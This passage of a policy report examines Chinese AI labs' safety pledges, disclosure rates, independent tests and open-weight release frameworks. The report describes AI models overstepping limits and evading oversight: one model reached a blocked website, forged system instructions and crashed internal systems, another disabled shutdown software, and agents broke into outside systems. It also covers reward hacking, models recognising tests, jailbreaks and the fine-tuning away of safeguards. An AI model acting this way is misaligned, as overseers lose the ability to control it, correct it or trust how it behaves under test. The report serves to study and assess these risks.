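Alliance signatories promise only "baselines". The Chinese wording, at least in the 2025 revision, is closer to baselines "that meet actual needs" (符合实际需求), and each company decides what it needs. No clause covers what happens when a model falls short. The testing clause is mostly about whether a model works well, such as whether a medical chatbot recommends the right dose. Red-teaming might include checking whether the same chatbot could help someone make a pathogen, but no signatory has specifically promised to check this.

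Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the alliance's, because some of the wording is identical. If he is right, the Chinese drafters had seen the thresholds and the stopping clause and left them out. He suggests they did so because the Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI after its crackdown on technology companies, and red lines could have looked like more restriction.

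The alliance pledge is stronger on open models, which the Seoul text does not address even though Meta and Mistral had signed it. The pledge is also more detailed on data and infrastructure. These clauses mostly protect customers and networks, so they fall under the security sense of *anquan*.

The Seoul text also has gaps. It applies only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", but gives no date for the comparison. If the standard rises as new models come out, Zhipu could argue that it has never built a model the pledge covers. GLM-5.3 far exceeds the most advanced models of May 2024, so the pledge would cover it if the standard were fixed at that date. Companies may also withhold information that would increase risk or reveal too much about their business. They should still share it with trusted bodies such as their home government, which for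 Zhipu is the Chinese government.

DeepSeek was long silent about the dangers of AGI, but by signing the alliance pledge in December 2024, it promised to assess risks that include "uncontrollable elements" in agents. The phrase briefly refers to something close to loss of control, which the company's own policy listed as a main risk two years later.

In July 2025 several state institutes and Tsinghua University released a revised version of the pledge, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), from the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese universities and research institutes. The revised text adds promises to prevent the "abuse" of AI in high-risk scenarios and to cooperate internationally, but it drops the phrase "uncontrollable elements" from both the Chinese and the English. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious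 About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 commentary, described the new version as putting marginally more emphasis on frontier risks. That is true of misuse by people, but the revised pledge is weaker than the original on AI that acts outside human direction.

### What they did afterwards

The Seoul pledge contains one promise that anybody can check, to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, found that none of the three Chinese signatories had done so. They first reported this in November 2025 and repeated it in the version they published for a conference in June 2026.

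They also found that eight of the 20 signatories had missed the target. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an American group that evaluates AI models, shows which ones. Besides Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, it names Inflection AI, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi as having published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices. So five of the 17 signatories from outside China missed the target, compared with all three from China. MiniMax and 01.AI have a partial excuse, since the British government added them to the list of signatories days before the deadline, but that does not explain why they had still published nothing 16 months later.

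By December 2026, Zhipu had come closest of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul pledge to publishing the framework that the pledge requires, with one for open-weight models that it wrote with Concordia AI. There is no sign that MiniMax or 01.AI had published one. DeepSeek never signed the pledge, but that month it released a summary of its own risk policy, which is closer to a framework than anything MiniMax or 01.AI is known to have published.

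*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, so unattainable criteria do not fully explain the low scores. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have broken their commitments.

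Zhang and colleagues note that one signatory, Anthropic, removed from its policy in February 2026 the commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Its stated reason was that one company cannot solve the problem by stopping alone. The Seoul text permits companies to change their approach if they explain the change publicly, but it is hard to see how dropping the pause fits with clause IV.

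Outsiders have much less evidence for judging whether companies keep the alliance pledge, because a company could red-team a model without telling anyone the results and still meet its commitment on testing. Some circulating versions of the pledge are also stronger than the original. Zhang and colleagues quote the 2024 signatories as pledging "alignment checks" throughout a model's life, but those words are in neither AGORA's copy nor the 2025 revision. They may come from a companion document.

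When the revised pledge came out, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the ministry's think tank, said it would work with signatories on disclosure and on testing whether they kept their promises. AI Frontiers treated DeepSeek's absence from this second round as significant. One innocent explanation is that the revised text was mainly a plan for the alliance's next work and earlier signatories had no need to sign again. Signing was evidently possible, though, since Zhang and colleagues report that five new companies did so.

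The alliance has kept adding promises, including a separate set it led on the safety of AI agents. Thirteen Chinese companies signed that set, according to issue 26 of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. There is less evidence that the companies have acted on any of these promises. In October 2026, the newsletter reported on a new safety department at ByteDance. The department fits the promise of a specialist team, but it came 22 months after ByteDance signed.

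### Who goes to the dialogues

Chinese companies often speak at the large conferences but take part much less often in the smaller groups where scientists and officials discuss catastrophic risks.

| Forum | Part played by Chinese AI companies | Others involved | What came out of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Small; most of the prominent Chinese signatories are scientists | Leading Chinese and Western researchers | Joint statements, most recently from London in April 2026 |
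| World AI Conference, Shanghai | Speakers and exhibitors | Li Qiang (2025), Xi Jinping (2026), foreign scientists | Revised alliance pledge (2025); a treaty among 29 governments (2026) |
| World Internet Conference, Wuzhen | Speakers; contributors to a 2026 safety report | Officials and academics | A report that binds nobody |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul pledge just beforehand | Chinese officials and research institutes | Launch of CnAISDA |
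| CnAISDA | None among its listed leaders | Tsinghua, state laboratories, think tanks | Revised alliance pledge |
| US–China government talks | None reported | Ministries and agencies | A dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring scientists together to agree on warnings and recommendations. In September 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and Zhang Hongjiang, a veteran of China's AI industry, joined foreign experts in calling on governments to set up institutions for AI emergencies. The statement does not commit DeepSeek or Alibaba to anything, but it may reach people who write the rules, because Xue advises the State Council.

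CnAISDA has many of the same people. Besides Yao and Xue, its leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Zeng Yi, the Beijing institute director who opposes building superintelligence until it is certain to be controllable. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, called its emergence a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI. In its founding document, the association called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Seoul signatories had promised something similar, but the alliance signatories had not. The association was in no position, however, to hold companies to such thresholds. AI Frontiers found in October 2025 that it had no dedicated staff or budget and mainly represented China abroad.

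Companies and safety experts both attend the World AI Conference but tend to focus on different topics. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 conference says that CnAISDA hosted its first plenary on AI safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yao attended. Yan Junjie of MiniMax spoke in his keynote that year about everyone having AI. The founding signatories of the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2026 were 29 governments.

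Companies have contributed most directly through the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Its *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, lists staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent among its contributors, but nobody from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot or ByteDance. Zeng Yi led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. For risks that could be widespread and hard to reverse, the paper recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance, and keeping a way to shut the system down. It also calls for developers to proceed cautiously with advances that could lead to superintelligence until they have established that the systems are safe and controllable.

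These recommendations go well beyond the alliance pledge, and employees of at least five companies that signed the pledge helped with the report. The writing group states that the conclusions are not the position of any institution, so the recommendations should not be read as company policy. The report is probably also the paper on pathogen design that Inc. Russia credited to Tencent, Alibaba and Huawei. The Wuzhen report does contain a warning about pathogen design, but the warning summarizes what scientists had said at their dialogue in London in April.

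The organisers themselves may have limited interest in these risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* observed that the official summaries of the main sessions at Wuzhen in 2025 barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. It concluded that experts, not political leaders, were driving the discussion of frontier risks there.

Companies sometimes take part through policy researchers instead of the people who train models. In July 2024, Huawei and the research institutes of Alibaba, Tencent and SenseTime helped found the West Bund Dialogue, a network on AI safety and governance in Shanghai. Most of the other founders listed in the network's launch document are universities. The founders agreed on four broad principles, including openness and respect for science, and promised to share knowledge of risks. A researcher at the Tencent Research Institute could learn about risks through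 the network but have no say over when Tencent releases a model.

### The US–China talks

The first government talks on AI between China and the United States took place in Geneva in May 2024. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) lists five Chinese ministries and agencies and three American ones, but no companies. China used the meeting partly to complain about American technology restrictions. Later that year, the two presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and then direct talks on AI safety stopped.

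Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to resume government talks on AI. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) said this would end a two-year freeze. The two leaders settled on a format at the White House in September. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, the Americans call it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and expected the first session in November. The Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called it the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

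On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying that the US and China had established an AI dialogue and were setting up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. He expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but the quotations come from a speech to an American audience. Business people and think tanks attended a different US–China meeting in Beijing the next day. Anews' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026) describes that meeting as about relations in general, so it is not evidence that companies took part in the AI talks.

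The talks could still affect the labs. Chinese officials cannot explain how DeepSeek or Alibaba tests a model, or warn Washington of an accident, unless the company involved tells them. If the talks go into any detail, the Chinese government will have a new reason to ask its companies for information that the alliance pledge lets them keep private.

### Whether joining changes conduct

The strongest evidence that a pledge can change conduct comes from outside China. Most of the 12 companies with published frameworks had none before the Seoul summit and produced them after promising to do so by a fixed date. Some governments then built on these documents. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and Stelling and colleagues note that a violation can cost up to $1 million.

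China has its own precedent in the alliance's working groups, which, according to Singer, drew up a joint pledge on self-discipline in 2019 and 2020 and made recommendations that became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs an alliance pledge therefore gets early notice of what the ministry may later require, and has a reason to prepare even if nobody is checking yet.

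Among the Chinese labs, Zhipu's handling of GLM-5.3 is the best evidence that the Seoul pledge affected a company's behavior. Zhipu, the first Chinese company to sign, carried out security reviews before it published the model's weights in August 2026, which is roughly what clause I calls for. But Zhipu had signed more than two years earlier, and the model's ability to find software flaws gave the company an obvious reason to be careful, so it might well have done the same without the pledge.

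MiniMax is the clearest case of signalling. It joined the Seoul list days before the deadline for publishing the document it had promised, which placed it beside OpenAI and Google just before an international summit. It apparently never published the document. Missing the deadline seems to have had no consequences for the company, which listed its shares in Hong Kong less than a year later. The alliance pledge has also brought its signatories credit. In February 2026 China Daily, a state newspaper, reported that the *International AI Safety Report* had highlighted the 17 companies' commitments.

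Whether a company has signed a pledge is also a poor predictor of how it behaves. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three developers. xAI had signed the Seoul pledge and published a framework, Mistral had signed it but published no framework, and DeepSeek had signed only the alliance pledge. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its grades are partly matters of judgment, but it would have to be badly wrong about all three companies for a signature to look like evidence of good practice. Moonshot signed neither original pledge, yet it filtered dangerous material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

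So far, the pledges look more like signals than constraints on the Chinese labs. Only the Seoul framework promise had a date that outsiders could check, and all three Chinese signatories missed it. In November 2026, almost two years after the alliance's members made their commitments, the Wuzhen report was still calling for a way to verify that companies keep theirs. The ministry could change this more easily than another summit could. It already guides the alliance. If it required the companies to publish their baselines and say what they would do when a model failed to meet them, the missing half of the Seoul pledge would apply to companies that never signed it.

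## What safety tests and disclosures show

The pledges ask companies to test their models and tell the public something about the results. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reported finding a published safety result for 31 of 857 models (3.6%) that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only nine of those results were available by the time the model launched. A Reuters story in the Indian Express lists the companies as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun, another Chinese start-up.

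### What SemiAnalysis counted

A result counted only if it was specific and reported for a named model. It could concern harmful output, jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. General statements that the company had evaluated the model or made it safe did not count.

According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), DeepSeek says in its public explanation of its training methods that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks and is developing internal systems to manage risk. The explanation does not specify which models DeepSeek tested or how they performed. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. Another 13 apparently came with some safety information but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

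The percentage depends heavily on how many versions of a model a company releases. SemiAnalysis included 741 product models and 116 research models, and it did not apply a flagship model's result to its other sizes and versions. For example, Baidu published ten versions of Ernie 4.5 on one day, and a thorough test of the largest would have counted for only one of them. This rule is strict but defensible, because a smaller version may refuse dangerous requests less reliably. However, it also means that releasing more variants lowers a company's percentage, and SemiAnalysis warned readers not to turn the percentages into a ranking.

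The researchers searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports, so they measured what developers disclose and would probably have missed any results that outside testers published elsewhere. They gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the 3.6% cannot show that Chinese companies disclose less than American ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some major launches, but American companies also release small and specialised models, and the share of those with a matching result could be low too.

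SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had launched a frontier text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding does not depend on how many variants a company releases. For biology alone, OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 included questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, problems in virology, and mistakes that people make in real laboratories, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Tencent came closer in November 2026, after the count had ended, when it made claims about both hacking and biology for Hy4.

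### DeepSeek's record

In September 2025 an anonymous source told the press that DeepSeek ran internal evaluations for frontier risks. This is weak evidence because outsiders could not check who the source was, which models DeepSeek had tested, or what it had found.

DeepSeek had already published at least one unflattering result. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, written in the second half of 2025, cites a figure from the company's technical papers showing that jailbreaks worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek said a separate "risk control system" dealt with the problem. Researchers at the China Media Project then tried a simple trick on DeepSeek's own website, where that system should have been running, and easily got instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives. The same trick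 worked on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. OpenAI closed the researchers' accounts after a single attempt.

Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety testing in the system card for DeepSeek V3.2, which was released in December 2025. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests and not published the results, and he thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. But he argued that some later model would be dangerous, and that DeepSeek needed to find that out before it published the weights. The anonymous source could still have been right, but a user deciding whether to run V3.2 had no more information than if DeepSeek had never tested it.

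By September 2026 DeepSeek was publishing more, though not always as safety information. In the technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company says the model sets a new record among open models on cybersecurity tasks. It presents this as an achievement, alongside scores for programming and science. The result would also matter in a safety assessment, where the company would have to explain what it had done about the danger.

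DeepSeek has been more open about its models misbehaving during training. Colville judged it the most forthcoming of the Chinese labs on this because it reported that a model had reached a website after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. Engineers at other labs would find both the scores and the failures useful, so DeepSeek may be publishing what its researchers think other researchers want to know. That would fit Liang Wenfeng's reasons for openness.

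The most detailed independent tests came from Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety company whose core members are from Tsinghua University. It ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash-1017, which DeepSeek released on 17 October 2026. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, a Reuters story, says the evaluations covered whether the model, working as an agent, would go beyond a user's instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. Fangcun used the same public interface as any paying developer and said it had received no money, free computing power or special access from DeepSeek. Testing began on 4 October, before this version came out, so the early runs were presumably on the older models used for comparison.

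The new version did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including scenarios about blackmail, access to dangerous tools and explicit instructions to allow a shutdown. Fangcun also found that the model sometimes disabled software intended to shut it down, though very rarely when told to allow the shutdown. According to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, the results approached or matched those of leading closed models in several areas. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told the newspaper that the problems were industry-wide and not specific to DeepSeek. Li, whose business would benefit, also rightly said that the industry would need more independent testers as it grew.

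Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. *SayDo* (2026), another group's benchmark that follows models from chat to controlling robots, supports this. V4.1 Flash's written reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 255 of 660 episodes with a hazardous task, or 39%. Two other ways of labelling the reasoning gave similar figures, 40% and 42%. The model also suspected a test in 31% of harmless episodes, so danger was not the only thing that made it suspicious. These figures could be too low, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

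Suspecting a test could bias Fangcun's results in either direction. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is, but a model might also take more risks in a situation it treats as fictional. The improvement over earlier versions is also uncertain, because a newer model might recognise tests more often as well as behave better. Fangcun could separate these effects by comparing episodes in which the model suspected a test with those in which it did not. It may also be possible to write tests that arouse less suspicion. Across the six groups of hazardous episodes in *SayDo*, the share in which V4.1 Flash suspected a test ranged from 9% to 61%.

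### Strong models that refuse little

Independent testers agree on how capable Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was when it came out in June 2026. CAISI (2026) found that it was about as good overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

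SaferAI, a non-profit, also tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of them and was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biological tasks.

Refusing such tasks is not always right, because people who defend networks or develop vaccines need much of the same knowledge. But a model that never refuses isn't distinguishing between good and bad reasons for asking. Tang Jie wrote in July that Zhipu insists on building ethics and law into its models as axioms, but GLM-5.2 refused none of these tasks.

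Moonshot's Kimi K3 did little better. It was stronger than GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks but well behind the leading American models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the British and American government testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits or offensive operations. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the test environment K3 left in August came from UK AISI. Several American models had earlier hacked outside organisations during tests.

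CAISI notes that users can get around the safeguards of a model they run themselves, so the lack of refusals matters most on the companies' own services, which people can use without technical skill. For downloaded weights, the model's capabilities matter more. Testing before release is therefore more important for Zhipu and Moonshot than for a company that can still block requests after launch.

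### Zhipu's warning and its vulnerability list

Zhipu was much more open about its next model. On 14 August 2026 it warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench, and arranged for selected security companies and other partners to evaluate the model during the delay. Users could therefore learn of the danger before downloading the model, which was impossible for almost all the releases SemiAnalysis counted.

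Zhipu took down its public list of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, in favour of state databases. Colville sees the removal as a sign that even labs that want to disclose such information need the government's permission. Chinese rules do control how companies and researchers disclose network vulnerabilities, but there is no public evidence that officials ordered Zhipu to remove the list. The company may have decided on its own that the official channel was safer.

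The listed vulnerabilities were already publicly known, so the list would have been of little use to attackers, and removing it can't have prevented much harm. The list gave outsiders useful evidence of what GLM-5.3 could do in real software rather than on a benchmark. If the state databases don't record which model found a flaw, that evidence will disappear even though every flaw is still reported. The removal does not show that GLM-5.3 was unsafe or that Zhipu had misled anyone.

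### Chinese and American developers compared

The most recent *AI Safety Index*, from July 2026, graded American and Chinese developers by the same criteria. Seven experts, including Zeng Yi of the Beijing safety institute, graded nine companies on evidence that the Future of Life Institute collected up to 3 June.

| Developer | Country | Overall | Previous grade (winter 2025) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing | Existential safety |
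|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | C+ | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C | C | C+ | C | B- | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | D | D+ | D- | D+ | F |
| Zhipu | China | D- | D | F | C- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | D- | F | C- | D | F |
| xAI | US | F | D | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | D | F | D- | D- | F |
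| Mistral | France | F | Not graded | F | F | D- | F |

All three Chinese companies did worse than the four best American-owned developers, but Zhipu and Alibaba did better than xAI. Their best grades were for current harms, where they also beat Meta. That category includes harmful content and privacy, which Chinese rules have covered for years. They failed in risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities. The reviewers attributed the Chinese companies' ratings more to regulation than to the companies' leadership on safety.

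A company that tests its models but does not disclose the tests could fail in risk assessment only because the reviewers had nothing to grade. That may have happened to DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not answer the institute's questionnaire. Zhipu answered and still failed, although the questionnaire included questions about outside testing before release and let companies describe unpublished work. Zhipu's grade came before its work on GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek's grade does not reflect Fangcun's results or the risk policy of December 2026.

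American companies also disclose less than they used to. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers each year on how much they publish about their main models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers changed some of the criteria. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the middle. The index covers much more than safety, including training data and computing power, but it compares Chinese and American companies directly.

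A model's nationality predicts its behaviour in safety tests less than one might expect. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that UK AISI found every model it tested would sometimes cheat to reach an objective. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, began publishing comparisons on 17 benchmarks in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places for avoiding reward hacking, and the best of them had a rate of 0.8%. Open models from Zhipu, Moonshot and the American company Nvidia were among the worst, and Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. Nvidia's open Nemotron model also did worst at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it was reading.

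The two best American labs clearly lead on this measure, but American developers as a group do not. Gray Swan found that open models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. Since most leading Chinese models are open, anyone who compares the two countries without accounting for this will wrongly attribute some of the difference to nationality.

### How the companies might reply

Companies may test their models in private, as SemiAnalysis accepts. The work of CAICT, the technology ministry's think tank, is better evidence of this than the anonymous account of September 2025. CAICT has run a safety benchmark since April 2024 and works with the industry alliance to get companies to take part, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. At least some of the 813 releases without a disclosure were therefore probably tested.

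Even if the labs test privately, outsiders still found problems in the released models. If Zhipu tested whether GLM-5.2 would help with a cyberattack, it missed the problem, failed to fix it or decided that the risk was acceptable, and users would need to know which. A company may have good reasons to withhold its test questions, because some could help an attacker, but it could usually publish a score and a short description of the method. DeepSeek and Zhipu already publish these for hacking benchmarks to show how capable a model is.

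Companies could also say that they report to the Chinese authorities instead of the public, which is a good answer on harmful content, covered by the security assessment of public chatbots, but a weaker one on catastrophic risks. China's latest AI Safety Governance Framework describes models that deceive their testers or hide what they can do, but SemiAnalysis found that it imposes no duties linked to a model's capability. The binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users. Reports made only to the authorities also give no information to developers in other countries who download Chinese models.

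Limited resources may explain why Chinese safety work is less extensive, but they do not explain why the companies publish so few results from it. In 2025, DeepSeek or Moonshot could reasonably have cited having less money, fewer chips and a smaller staff than OpenAI as a reason not to do some kinds of work. Trials that compare people doing laboratory tasks with and without a model are slow and expensive, and chips used for testing are unavailable for training. But Fangcun completed 34 evaluations in about three weeks without special access or free computing power, and DeepSeek could afford the same after its two funding rounds. Alibaba is also much richer than Zhipu, yet the index gave the two almost identical scores, 0.87 and 0.88 on a scale that goes up to 4.3.

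The best reply is that open weights let outsiders do the checking. CAISI ran DeepSeek's V4 on computers it rented, so it could test the model without DeepSeek's cooperation and confirm one of the company's published scores. Li Xiaojian of Fangcun also argues that open weights give outside researchers more chances to scrutinize models, since they cannot see inside a closed one. If Tang's interpretability research succeeds, others will be able to use it on GLM models and check his claims.

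Yet many of the tests don't need the weights. Fangcun tested DeepSeek's model through the public interface, and *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included ByteDance's Doubao alongside closed American models. Outsiders also can't learn from the weights what data a company used or what went wrong during training. The Stanford researchers found that open weights do not guarantee transparency, and DeepSeek was one of their low-scoring examples.

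Timing is a bigger weakness of this reply. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Zhipu released the weights. If CAISI had discovered a serious biological danger, it would have been too late to recall copies already downloaded. Zhipu gave outside testers two weeks with GLM-5.3 before release, when it could still have acted on their findings.

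## Whether the strongest models should stay open

After Zhipu held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026, other Chinese developers also stopped treating publishing weights as automatic. Alibaba did not publish the weights of its newest flagship, and Tencent and Moonshot made their models worse at hacking. In November, Zhipu and Concordia AI set out a method for deciding which models to publish, and on 3 December DeepSeek announced its own conditions.

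### The case for publishing

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from Concordia AI and Zhipu, groups the benefits of open weights under four headings: outside scrutiny, research, wider use and less concentrated power. A researcher who has the weights can record what happens inside a model, or retrain it to find abilities that its refusals hide. A hospital can run the model without sending patient records to anyone else, and speakers of a small language can adapt it if no company finds it worthwhile to serve them. Liang Wenfeng and Tang Jie have both cited the last benefit, less concentrated power.

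Most of these benefits don't require the strongest model. A hospital, for example, can usually manage with one that is six months old. Defence is the argument that applies most directly to the strongest models, because people protecting a network may face attackers who already have the best tools.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate. Open weights suit this work because an investigator has to give server logs, stolen passwords and the attackers' code to the model, and all of this can stay on the investigator's own machines. With a downloaded model, no provider can suspend the account midway or block a request because attack code looks like an attempt to hack someone. GLM-5.2 had refused none of the offensive-cyber tasks in SaferAI's tests, which is worrying in general but useful for analyzing an attack.

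The case also shows that keeping weights private does not prevent every harm, since the attacking agents ran on a closed developer's models. A closed model might also have done the defensive work, because a closed developer can give trusted defenders a version with fewer restrictions. Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic offers Mythos Preview this way to selected organisations for defensive work. The advantage of open weights is that Hugging Face did not need a developer's approval to use the model.

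### The case against

A developer cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. Transformer gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out after its release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate widely.

Users can also remove the safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid a model's safety training, and other research in which the model itself wrote the examples. Few people have the hardware to retrain the largest models, but one capable team can do it and post the result for everyone else. A company that retrains a model on ordinary business documents may also accidentally weaken its refusals and not notice.

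Misuse of open models is also harder to monitor. According to Ding and Anderson, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. If the hackers ran a downloaded copy, DeepSeek could not have seen or stopped the attacks.

The chief executive of Fangcun AI, which tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, says open weights allow more outside scrutiny. But the company's chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, argued in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that training alone cannot keep a model safe, and that the model also needs outside monitoring while it runs. A developer can guarantee such monitoring only when the model runs on its own computers.

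The strength of the defence argument depends on the danger. In cybersecurity, a model that finds a flaw also helps somebody fix it, so early access for defenders can leave everyone safer. Biology has no equivalent of a software update that reaches a billion machines in a week. A vaccine takes months at best, and people still have to receive it. Publishing a model that is good at hacking is therefore easier to defend than publishing one equally good at designing pathogens.

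### The Concordia AI and Zhipu framework

Five people from Concordia AI and three from Zhipu wrote the framework. They limit it to open-weight models that approach or match the frontier in dangerous abilities, to avoid burdening smaller projects. Its six stages come from a more general framework that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July. The July framework often assumes the developer controls access to the model, so Tse and colleagues go through it stage by stage and replace whatever stops working once the weights are public.

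| Stage | Ordinary task | What changes for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | List the ways the model could cause harm | Add tampering, misuse nobody can see, and flaws that spread to every product built on the model |
| Risk thresholds | Set red lines (unacceptable outcomes) and yellow lines (early warnings) | Leave a wider margin of safety |
| Risk analysis | Test the model | Also test versions that somebody has retrained to be as dangerous as possible |
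| Risk evaluation | Place the model in a green, yellow or red zone | Publish if green, restrict or stage the release if yellow, suspend it if red |
| Risk mitigation | Add safeguards | Rely on measures taken before release, especially filtering the training data |
| Risk governance | Assign responsibility inside the company | Extend it to download sites and to companies that adapt the model |

A developer considers four dimensions together to decide how wide the margin should be. *Deployment environment* covers where and under what rules people will use the model. *Threat source* covers who or what might cause harm, from an ordinary user with a published jailbreak to a group with the resources of an AI lab. *Enabling capability* is what the model can do to make the harm possible. *Societal resilience* is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it, which improves, for example,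 when companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests. The first three determine the exposure, and a model crosses the threshold when the exposure exceeds what the society can absorb.

Open weights worsen the first three dimensions. People can run the model anywhere, the developer cannot turn anyone away, and the relevant capability is whatever a skilled attacker could get out of the model. Suppose a hosted model refuses 95 of every 100 dangerous requests. With its refusals removed, the same model would answer all 100 instead of 5, even though its capabilities have not changed. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend treating an open-weight model as too dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They do not say how much lower.

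Open weights may improve the fourth dimension, since defenders get the model too. Tse and colleagues accept that this could eventually justify higher thresholds. They also write that the same model may be above the threshold in one society and below it in another. Separate thresholds work for a product sold country by country, but published weights reach every country on the same day. If a pathogen can cross borders, the threshold should be based on the least prepared country, which the framework does not require.

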